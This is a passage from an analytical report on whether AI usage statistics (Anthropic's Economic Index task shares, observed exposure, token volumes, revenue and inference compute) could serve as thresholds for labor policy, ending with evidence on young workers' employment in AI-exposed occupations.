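Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people work with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further discussion, or only passes back corrections until the result is right. It counts as augmentation if the user is learning about something, improving a piece of work with Claude, or asking for feedback on their own work.

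| Share of Claude.ai conversations | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Ten most common tasks | 21% | 23% | 24% |

A trigger set to go off when automation overtook augmentation would have gone off in August 2025, but three months later the condition would no longer have held. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and a memory of past conversations, encouraged people to collaborate more. But it had also switched the model that does the sorting from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It says such changes tend to have a modest effect, but the whole movement is only four or five points, so even a modest effect could matter. Running both models on the same sample would show how much of the change came from the switch, just as the Census Bureau could ask an old and a new question side by side.

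The automation share also depends on the mix of users. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to delegate whole tasks. An influx of new users could therefore raise the automation share even if nobody changed how they worked.

Automation in this sense is also a poor measure of how much judgment the model exercises. A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation but leaves Claude few decisions to make. Anthropic rates autonomy separately, on a scale from 1 to 5.

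### The Index in 2026

The March report used samples of the same size from February 5 to 12. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24 percent in November, partly because programmers were moving to other Anthropic products. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. These changes don't mean that workers were using AI for fewer tasks.

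Holidays have been less of a problem since June, when Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling. The new data show how misleading a short sample can be. Personal use rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to almost 50 percent on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have given the false impression that AI was transforming tax preparation.

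The June report made other changes that make its figures hard to compare with earlier ones. It combined ordinary chats with Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out largely by itself, and it introduced a classifier for what each conversation produces. About 17 percent of conversations produced an explanation and 15 percent a document or report. The classifier is useful for a regulator because a finished report is easier to compare with a worker's output than a conversation about reports.

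Anthropic published the January report eight weeks after its sample ended and the March report a little under six weeks after. Those delays are short enough for most economic policy, but the company chooses when to publish and what to include. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index was still dated June 26. A law that relied on the Index would need some way to require Anthropic to publish the next edition.

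OpenAI has begun to release comparable data. Its *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts consumers' use of ChatGPT for work in nearly 100 countries into 165 activities. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions accounted for 21.6 percent of work requests in the US. Requests for advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 percent in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7 percent. These activities are much broader than O*NET tasks, and people in many occupations make decisions, so the data can't show which occupations are changing.

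### Two meanings of task share

Nearly all of these figures are shares of AI use. They answer the question of what people do with AI. A trigger for a particular occupation needs AI's share of the task, meaning how much of all the work of that kind people do with AI. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices processed in the economy | 100,000 | 100,000 |
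| Invoices processed with AI | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| All uses of AI | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Invoicing's share of AI use | 10% | 5% |
| AI's share of invoicing | 10% | 30% |

The share of AI use that goes to invoicing could halve in a year because people find many other uses for AI, even as the share of invoicing done with AI triples. A trigger based on the share of AI use would indicate that clerks had less to worry about, although their work changed more that year than in any other.

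The relationship between the two is

$$p = s \times \frac{A}{V}$$

where $p$ is AI's share of the task, $s$ is the task's share of AI use, $A$ is the total number of uses of AI, and $V$ is the total volume of the task. The Index supplies $s$. It draws samples of fixed size, so it contains no information about whether $A$ has grown, and conversation logs can't reveal $V$ at all, because they leave out everyone who does the task without AI.

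In the March report, for example, the share of the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent. But if the total number of conversations grew by more than about 26 percent between November and February, people were using Claude for those tasks more often than before. Computer tasks on ChatGPT may likewise have grown in number while their share fell. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that active users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so it is very unlikely that people were doing less computing work with AI.

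Comparing AI use with working time helps a little. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of sessions in Claude and 48.1 percent in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, compared with an estimated 27.6 percent of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis therefore makes up a larger share of scientists' Claude use than of their working time. But these figures don't show how much of their data analysis scientists do with AI, which could be 5 percent or 50 percent.

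The worker survey behind the St. Louis Fed paper comes closer to measuring AI's share of a task, because it asks people who do the task whether they use AI for it. For most tasks, fewer than half of them do. But the survey doesn't measure how much of the task they use AI for. If 40 percent of bookkeepers use AI, but each for only a tenth of their invoices, about 4 percent of invoices are done with AI.

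### From tasks to occupations

The simplest way to summarize an occupation is to count how many of its tasks appear in the logs. By the January report, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, up from 36 percent in earlier work. The figure barely changed in March. This measure is a poor trigger for two reasons. Anthropic calculates it by combining all its reports, so a task that has appeared once still counts even if people stop using AI for it. And a task needs only 15 conversations in a sample of a million to count, so more tasks would qualify in a larger sample even if nothing in the economy had changed.

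The January report improves on this with "effective AI coverage", which weights each task by the time it takes and by how often Claude succeeds at it. Data entry workers have among the highest effective coverage of any occupation, although only two of their nine tasks appear in the logs, because one of the two is entering data from documents, which takes up most of their day and which Claude does well. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time, so they rank lower than they would by a simple count of tasks.

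Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built a related measure for Anthropic called observed exposure. They wanted to identify vulnerable jobs before any displacement was visible, so they combined what models could do with what people use them for. They started with scores from 2023 that rate each O*NET task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A task gets 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. A task counts toward observed exposure if it is feasible on these scores and Claude's logs show enough work-related use of it. In outline,

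$$E = \sum_t w_t \, c_t \, m_t$$

where $w_t$ is the fraction of working time that task $t$ takes, and $c_t$ is 1 if the task counts and 0 if it does not. The weight $m_t$ is 1 for automated use and one half for augmentation.

Take a clerk who spends half the day on data entry that Claude can do alone, 30 percent on letters written together with Claude, and 20 percent talking to customers. The clerk's observed exposure is

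$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 65\%.$$

By this measure, computer programmers were the most exposed occupation at 75 percent, and data entry workers were at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers had no exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. For computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, observed exposure was 33 percent, while models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks. Much of that gap is probably due to law and habit rather than the models' ability. For example, authorizing drug refills is feasible according to the 2023 scores, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it.

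Observed exposure is the best of these measures for ranking occupations, but it is much less suited to a fixed threshold. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that giving augmentation half weight is a judgment call. They found that other reasonable choices leave the ranking of jobs almost unchanged, but the choice can still change whether a job crosses a threshold. If augmentation had a quarter weight, the clerk's exposure would be 57.5 percent, and a trigger set at 60 percent would not go off.

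The measure also stops responding to increased use too early. Once the logs show enough use of a task, $c_t$ is 1, and more use doesn't raise it. AI's share of data entry could then go from 2 to 80 percent without changing observed exposure, unless people also began to delegate more of it. Observed exposure is therefore a good way to detect that AI has reached an occupation, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the occupation's work is done with AI.

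The 2023 scores are a smaller problem for now. They are based on the assumption that a model can read only 2,000 words at a time, and any task rated infeasible isn't counted, however much people use Claude for it. Such tasks make up 3 percent of Claude's use, but that share could grow as models improve.

### One company's customers

Programmers are heavily overrepresented among Claude's users. Anthropic surveyed its users in spring 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. Only 12 percent of these respondents were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of US workers. The survey was voluntary, so respondents may differ from other users, but computing tasks make up a similar share of Claude's use.

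Other providers' data can look quite different. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. In Claude Code, almost half of research sessions were data analysis. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) matched 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini to its own list of scientific tasks. The results from the three providers can't simply be added together, because the categories don't match and a message is not the same unit as a session.

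A provider's task statistics can change when it wins customers from a competitor, even if AI use across the economy stays the same. Suppose a large bank moves its customer service from ChatGPT to Claude. Customer service would become a larger share of Claude's traffic, although the bank would still be using AI for the same work.

### A model that grades itself

According to the January report, which relied on Claude's own assessments, Claude succeeded in 67 percent of chats and 49 percent of API records. A wrong answer that the user accepts without complaint can easily look like a success in the transcript. An API record contains only one request and one response, so a failure that the software corrected a moment later still looks like a failure.

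Adjusting for these grades lowered Anthropic's estimate of how much AI could add to US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on chats and 1.0 based on the API. Before using its classifiers, the company compared them with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of chats in which users had given feedback. It describes the results as "directionally accurate", which is enough for studying patterns but not for telling whether a rate is 49 or 51 percent.

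Outside researchers have only begun to check these measurements. In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations through the same privacy-preserving tool. One of them, the AI evaluation organization METR, found that Claude's estimates of how long a task would take correlated with the time developers actually took. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because estimates that were all double the actual time would also correlate perfectly.

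The pilot also showed that the tool's results depend on how a researcher words each question. Errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

### Work that moves between products

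When programmers switch from the chat window to Claude Code, their work moves from one set of statistics to another. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in the API. Someone who tracked only the chat service would have wrongly concluded that programmers were losing interest in AI.

The move also changes how much work a single record covers. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and the Index labels each as a separate task. An afternoon of programming might be one conversation on Claude.ai but many records in the API, so even a total across both products would exaggerate the growth.

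People also delegate more in some products than in others. According to Anthropic, the typical blog post written in chat or Cowork takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session contains a single request. This is a real change in how people work, and a trigger for labor policy should probably respond to it. But only statistics that cover both kinds of product will show it, and an analyst would have to weight the products by something other than the number of records.

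### What a threshold for one occupation would need

If a law offered retraining to bookkeepers once AI's share of bookkeeping passed 30 percent, the agency applying it would need to know how many hours of bookkeeping people do and how many of those hours they use AI for. Workers report how often they do each task in O*NET surveys, and Anthropic has combined their answers with its own estimates of how long tasks take. A statistical agency could do better by asking a sample of bookkeepers to record their time.

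To measure the hours done with AI, the agency would need figures from every major provider in the same unit, such as hours of work or finished ledgers. The figures would have to include AI use inside accounting software, where the model's provider may see only API requests and not know whose books they concern. The providers would also have to use the same task list. OpenAI's 165 activities are groupings from the O*NET system, so Anthropic could combine its tasks to match them, but the result would be too coarse to measure bookkeepers' work. According to the St. Louis Fed paper, classifications of chat logs already tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations.

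A survey avoids most of these problems because it records people's occupations and covers every provider, but it needs a large sample. The Real-Time Population Survey's quarterly sample has only about seven workers per O*NET occupation. Estimating a share to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 workers per occupation, or around 308,000 for all 800 occupations. A survey of only the 20 occupations that a government is most worried about would need 7,700.

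That suggests using company logs to choose the 20 occupations, and a survey to decide whether any of them has crossed the threshold. The logs are fast and detailed enough to show where AI use is growing, and mistakes in them would only waste some interviews. With the workers' consent, the agency could also link their survey answers to their usage records, as Anthropic did with its own customers, to check how well people remember what they use AI for.

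## Token volumes and spending on AI

Providers also record how much text their models process, which is a much simpler measure than any task statistic. They count it in tokens because they bill most business customers that way. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), called tokens "another great proxy" for the scale at which people are adopting AI. If he is right, a government could set its threshold in tokens instead of using surveys.

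### What a token count includes

Every request to a language model has an input, which the model reads, and an output, which it writes. The input is usually much longer than the user's question, because the app also sends the earlier conversation, any attached documents and the developer's instructions. The output can be longer than the answer, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps that users often don't see. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) counts these reasoning tokens as output and defines token volume as input plus output.

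Much of the input is text the model has read before. A provider can store, or cache, its processing of that text and charge less for reusing it. In August 2026 OpenAI's price for its model GPT-5.5 was $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached ones and $30 per million output tokens, according to ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* (2026), a page that tracks AI prices. A request with 18,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and an answer of 500 would therefore cost

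$$\frac{18{,}000 \times 0.50 + 2{,}000 \times 5 + 500 \times 30}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.034$$

A simple total gives every token the same weight, although tokens differ in cost. In this request, cached text makes up 88 percent of the tokens and 26 percent of the cost, while the answer makes up 2 percent of the tokens and 44 percent of the cost.

Models turn images and sound into tokens too, but providers don't always bill for them by the token. OpenAI charges for its live translation model by the minute, so a token count compiled from customers' bills would miss that model's usage.

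### Who publishes figures

Google has published the most data on token volumes. Its products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Google (2025) reported two figures in between, 980 trillion in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October. The monthly total roughly doubled between the May and July 2025 announcements, but it is unlikely that people were doing twice as much with AI after two months.

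Google also reports its API traffic separately. That traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*) to nearly 32 billion in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). In May 2026 the API processed 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion a month, a quarter of Google's total. Much of the rest presumably came from products such as Search, where 2.5 billion people a month see AI summaries, many without having asked for them.

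Microsoft and OpenAI tend to announce counts of customers or users rather than total token volumes. Microsoft told investors in spring 2026 that over 300 customers were on track to process a trillion tokens each that year on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. That figure counts a customer that processes 20 trillion tokens the same as one that processes just over 1 trillion. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of its September developer event, gives a user count.

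Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, conducted the largest public study of tokens across providers. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to more than 300 models from over 60 companies. The researchers could see the length of each request and which model answered it, but not the text. OpenRouter's traffic grew from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion, according to a16z's *The State of AI*. It is doubtful that this traffic is representative, though Aubakirova and colleagues consider it so. A bank with a contract with one provider has little need for a service that switches between models, and about half of the tokens that went to open models were for role-play.

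Payment data cover more ordinary businesses. Ramp's AI Index (2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the more than 85,000 US businesses in its sample paid for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. According to TechInformed (2026), Ramp counts chatbot subscriptions, coding agents, API tokens and rented AI chips. Ramp can't count free tools or employees' personal accounts. It also publishes weekly token volumes and prices for customers that connect their AI accounts to its software, but warns that this smaller group is not representative.

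### The case for a token threshold

Providers already count tokens to bill their customers. Like Microsoft's telemetry, these counts don't rely on people to remember or report their AI use. A provider could publish last week's volume this week, far sooner than the Census Bureau or Microsoft publishes its adoption rate.

Tokens and spending also keep rising after adoption levels off. Between August and September 2026, the share of Ramp's businesses that paid for AI rose by only 0.6 points, while the median paying firm's spending per employee rose by 6.5 percent. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) announced in June that the company would focus on intensity of use because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%." Ramp's own index doesn't support that claim, since it was at 56 percent in July and had not risen by September. But intensity differs enough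 between firms to justify the focus. In September, the median paying firm spent $15.70 per employee and the top 1 percent spent $9,567.53, about 609 times as much.

The same gap means a few customers can substantially change the total. According to Pichai, top companies process about a trillion tokens a day. At that rate, one company would match a year of OpenRouter's traffic in just over three months. If a handful of software firms decided to rewrite their old code, a national token count could double, and a labor ministry would learn very little from the increase.

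### Why tokens are a poor unit of work

Falling prices can make token volumes a less reliable measure of AI adoption. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the White House that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use." Customers who pay less per token can afford to waste them, for example by sending a model a whole contract when one page would do.

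Token volume can outgrow spending within weeks. In Ramp's data, token volume rose by 37.1 percent between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, but spending rose by only 8.9 percent. OpenAI's average price fell by 42 percent. It may have fallen partly because GPT-6.1 Sol was released on September 29. *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, by the Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心 (2026), describes the model as nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

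Agents are a bigger problem. An agent works in steps, and at each step it usually reads everything it has done so far. If each step adds $m$ tokens, then over $k$ steps it reads

$$m + 2m + \dots + km = \frac{m\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

If an agent rereads all its earlier steps at each new one, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, it processes 55,000 tokens in ten steps and 210,000 in twenty. An agent that checks its work twice as often may do a better job, but it completes the same number of tasks. On OpenRouter, the average input grew from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average output from about 150 to 400. Programming requests, which routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, caused most of the growth in inputs. By late 2025 reasoning models handled more than half of the traffic, up from almost none a year earlier.

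Companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one company's tokenizer splits a report into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,300, a customer who switches to the second company adds 300 tokens to the national total for the same report. Text in some languages takes more tokens than the same text in English, so countries that use those languages would reach a per-person threshold with less AI use. A token threshold, like a token tax, would need a legal definition of a token.

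Nobody meters a model that runs on the user's own computer. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported over 900 million downloads of Google's Gemma models, which are small enough to run on local devices. One download may lead to a single experiment or years of daily use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small open models were losing share on OpenRouter, but noted that people often run such models themselves, so total use may have grown.

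Growth this fast would also make any fixed threshold short-lived. Google's total rose about 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. At that pace, a threshold set at ten times the current volume would go off after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6.7} \approx 1.2 \text{ years.}$$

### Breaking down the growth

Token volume is the product of three things:

$$\text{tokens} = \text{users} \times \text{tasks per user} \times \text{tokens per task}$$

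Suppose an AI service helps people answer customers' letters. In the first year, it drafts each reply in one pass. In the second year, an agent reads the customer's file, looks up the company's rules, and revises its draft.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1.25 million | ×1.25 |
| Tasks per user per month | 20 | 32 | ×1.6 |
| Tokens per task | 5,000 | 25,000 | ×5 |
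| Tasks per month | 20 million | 40 million | ×2 |
| Tokens per month | 100 billion | 1 trillion | ×10 |
| Price per million tokens | $4.00 | $1.20 | ×0.3 |
| Spending per month | $400,000 | $1.2 million | ×3 |
| Cost per task | 2 cents | 3 cents | ×1.5 |

Token volume rises tenfold, but people answer only twice as many letters with AI, because each task uses five times as many tokens. The three factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and tokens per task account for $\ln 5 / \ln 10$, or 70 percent, of the growth. A government that took the tenfold rise to mean ten times as much work would overestimate the amount of work done with AI by a factor of five.

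OpenRouter's real figures look similar. Its token volume grew about tenfold, but the average request grew 3.9-fold, from roughly 1,650 to 6,400 tokens of input and output combined, so the number of requests grew only about 2.6-fold. The study's separate series on average length rose from under 2,000 tokens to over 5,400, which implies that the number of requests grew about 3.7-fold. Both estimates are rough because the periods don't match exactly. The number of tasks may have grown even less, since an agent makes many requests to finish one task.

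Google's figures are less favorable to this argument. In the year to May 2026, monthly users of its Gemini app rose from 400 million to over 900 million, and daily requests grew more than sevenfold. Requests grew at least as fast as Google's total token volume, which suggests that most of the growth in the app was real use. But the app is only part of Google's traffic, and some of the extra requests may be follow-up questions about the same task.

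It would help if companies published all three factors, and Microsoft comes fairly close with Foundry. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* reports that in the year to July 2026, the number of paying customers rose by more than 60 percent, revenue more than doubled, and the number of customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year quadrupled. A rule that took effect "when use of the platform doubles" might or might not have been triggered, depending on which of these figures the rule was based on.

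### Revenue and price-adjusted spending

Revenue is less sensitive to waste than token counts are, because customers have to pay for what they use. It also gives more weight to an expensive model's answer than to a page of cached text. While Google's API traffic grew about 4.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The comparison is loose because Google Cloud also sells storage and ordinary computing.

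Revenue excludes free use, and it can rise without AI doing more work. OpenAI's fastest tier for GPT-6 Astra costs six times the standard price, so a customer who wants faster results can spend six times as much on the same job. Revenue can also fall when use rises. If the price of a task halves and people do 50 percent more tasks, revenue drops by a quarter.

Economists normally adjust for changing prices by dividing spending by a price index. Dividing AI spending by the price per token only gives the growth in tokens. In the letter-writing example, spending triples while the price per token falls to 0.3 of its old level, so the result is $3 / 0.3 = 10$. The cost per task rises to 1.5 times its old level, and dividing by that gives $3 / 1.5 = 2$, the true growth in letters answered.

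A useful index would therefore track the cost of finished work. A statistical agency could choose a fixed set of jobs, such as reconciling a month of invoices or translating a ten-page contract, and regularly record what businesses pay to have AI do them to an acceptable standard. Like the lists agencies use to measure consumer prices, this one would go out of date as people found new uses for AI. Lehane's tenfold yearly fall would be a bad index for this purpose because many customers spend the savings on a better model. Treating that spending as if it had bought last year's ability would greatly exaggerate the growth in work.

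Ramp's growth rates for spending and volume imply that the average price fell by 21 percent in four weeks, but its price series for OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 27 percent. Those two companies receive about 95 percent of the spending, so the remaining providers can't explain the difference. Ramp may weight the models differently in the two calculations. The discrepancy is harmless in a monthly newsletter, but it would lead to a lawsuit if a retraining program depended on the result.

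### Inference compute

Inference compute is the number of operations a model performs while answering requests, as opposed to during training. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so

$$I \approx 2 \times N \times T$$

where $I$ is inference compute, $N$ is the number of active parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens the model actually processes. A million tokens take about 7.4 × 10^16 operations on a model with 37 billion active parameters, and ten times as many on a model ten times the size. Unlike a token count, this measure distinguishes a small model from a large one, and leaving out stored text that the model doesn't process again is easy. It also includes free users and a company's internal use.

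Compute still measures how much processing AI systems do, not how much useful work they produce. A more efficient model does the same work with fewer operations, and the extra steps that inflate an agent's token count also use computing power. This is fine for planning electricity supply, and inference compute is probably the best trigger for that purpose, but as a trigger for labor policy it has most of the same faults as token counts.

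Spending on compute is easier to find than the amount of compute used, but it follows demand poorly. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare AI companies to airlines, which pay for leased planes whether or not they fill the seats. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, its compute costs rose by 64 percent and its revenue by 144 percent. In the third quarter, costs rose by 77 percent and revenue by 47 percent, partly because the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at prices well above what it usually pays. Anthropic is also starting to lease equipment directly, which spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

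### What a regulator could audit

Revenue is the only one of these measures that outside auditors already check. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to publish audited accounts for 2025 and unaudited ones for 2026. Its third-quarter results came out on November 2, about five weeks after the quarter ended, which is fast enough for most economic policy.

A law would still have to define revenue carefully. Anthropic's "run-rate" revenue was $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). A run-rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Anthropic would have crossed a threshold of $40 billion a year in May if the law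 used the run-rate, but not even by the end of September if it used revenue over the previous twelve months, which was then at most $37.8 billion.

Revenue is also hard to compare because AI companies count sales through other companies differently. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 there and the marketplace keeps $20, one AI company might report revenue of $100 and another $80. Futurum notes that Anthropic's method makes its figures look larger than those of competitors that report only their own share. A regulator could require every company to use the same method. It could also ask for revenue by country and industry, which a trigger for national labor policy would need.

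Token volumes are harder to audit, though not impossible. Anthropic left them out of its filing, along with revenue per token and the share of its computing capacity in use. Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to require such figures under common definitions. Regulators already require oil and gas producers to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of a barrel of oil or its equivalent in gas.

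AI companies could similarly convert their token counts into input-token equivalents. At the GPT-5.5 prices above, a cached token counts as a tenth of an ordinary input token and an output token counts as six, so the request with 20,500 tokens becomes 6,800 input equivalents. This would keep cached text from dominating the total, but it would not correct for differences between companies' tokenizers or for agents that take more steps.

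An auditor can check paid API tokens against bills, since tokens multiplied by their prices should equal revenue. Free chats and flat-rate subscriptions cannot be checked this way, because users pay nothing extra when they use more. The same is true of a company's internal use, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* describes staff inflating their own token counts. Inference compute is even harder to check, because the same chips can both train models and answer customers. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters, but they need the company's own logs to tell which the chips were doing.

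A regulator that needs a working trigger now should use revenue, define it in the rule, and also collect paid token volumes to check whether use is growing faster than revenue because prices are falling. If revenue is flat while token volume triples, the agency could run a survey to find out whether people are doing more work with AI or their agents are just reading more. The survey should also cover models that people run on their own machines, which appear in neither figure.

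## Whether adoption data give early warning of job losses

Any of these adoption figures would help a labor ministry only if it changed well before people lost work. Employment is the best test case, because governments have counted jobs for decades and economists have spent years looking for AI's effects on them.

### What adoption has to predict

Adoption is a leading indicator of job losses only if it rises before employers cut jobs or stop hiring. Adding adoption data must also make forecasts more accurate than they would be with existing statistics alone, when tested on months not used to build them. Testing on unused months matters because AI use has risen almost continuously since 2022, so it will appear to predict anything else that has steadily risen or fallen since then.

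An economist could run the test with a simple forecasting equation,

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta y_t + \gamma A_t + \varepsilon$$

where $y_t$ is an occupation's job growth now, $y_{t+h}$ is its growth $h$ months later, and $A_t$ is the share of its workers who use AI. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from past data, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The economist would estimate the constants on data from 2023 to 2025, say, forecast 2026, and then repeat the exercise without $A_t$. If the errors are no smaller with AI use in the equation, adoption adds nothing.

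Earlier attempts to identify vulnerable jobs did badly. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a prominent measure that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The US government's forecasts for each occupation have usually got the direction right, but have added little predictive value beyond extending past growth in a straight line.

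Most studies of AI and jobs use theoretical exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, rather than measuring adoption. A score fixed in 2023 can rank occupations, but it never rises, so it can't cross a threshold or give early warning of job losses. Exposure also differs from actual use. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports little correlation between exposure and use of Claude.

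### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

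Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 19\%$$

below where it would be if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not lay more of them off. Base pay hardly changed.

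Brynjolfsson and colleagues also analyzed data on Claude usage, which are closer to a measure of adoption. Where people mostly used Claude to automate an occupation's tasks, young workers' employment fell. Once they allowed for the type of use, the overall amount of use had no statistically significant link with young workers' employment. This weakens the case for a trigger based on a plain adoption rate, which doesn't distinguish between types of use.

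Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so something other than AI could explain the gap. The table shows how much of the gap remains after accounting for three other possible explanations. It compares the most and least exposed groups, using data from firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

| Factor allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
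| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Rising interest rates are an obvious possible cause of job losses because the increases began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The sensitivity measure is imperfect, since it dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries.

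Education matters much more. Allowing for it halves the estimate, and after allowing for all three factors the gap is no longer statistically significant. The smaller estimate is better if graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

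Researchers still disagree about how much of the apparent effect of AI is due to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job postings, in which remote work accounts for much of it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young.

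A correction of pandemic overhiring explains some of the decline, but probably not all of it. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. By November 2022, relative employment was back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level. A simple correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

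The size of the national effect is much less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree most on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The decline in office industries therefore looks real, but applying the 19 percent to the whole country would be a mistake.

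### Whether adoption came first

Even if AI caused much of this decline, an adoption trigger would have needed to go off before the decline began to give early warning. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note on their earlier results, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that the decline becomes notable only in 2024 once they allow for changes that affect a whole firm. They accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the fall before 2024.

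Most adoption data came too late to warn of job losses even if those losses began in 2024. The Census Bureau's survey found that 3.7 percent of firms used AI in September 2023, and few legislators would have chosen a threshold that low. The quarterly survey of workers first included questions about AI in August 2024, when more than a quarter of workers already used it each week. Almost any realistic trigger would have been reached only after job losses among young workers had begun.

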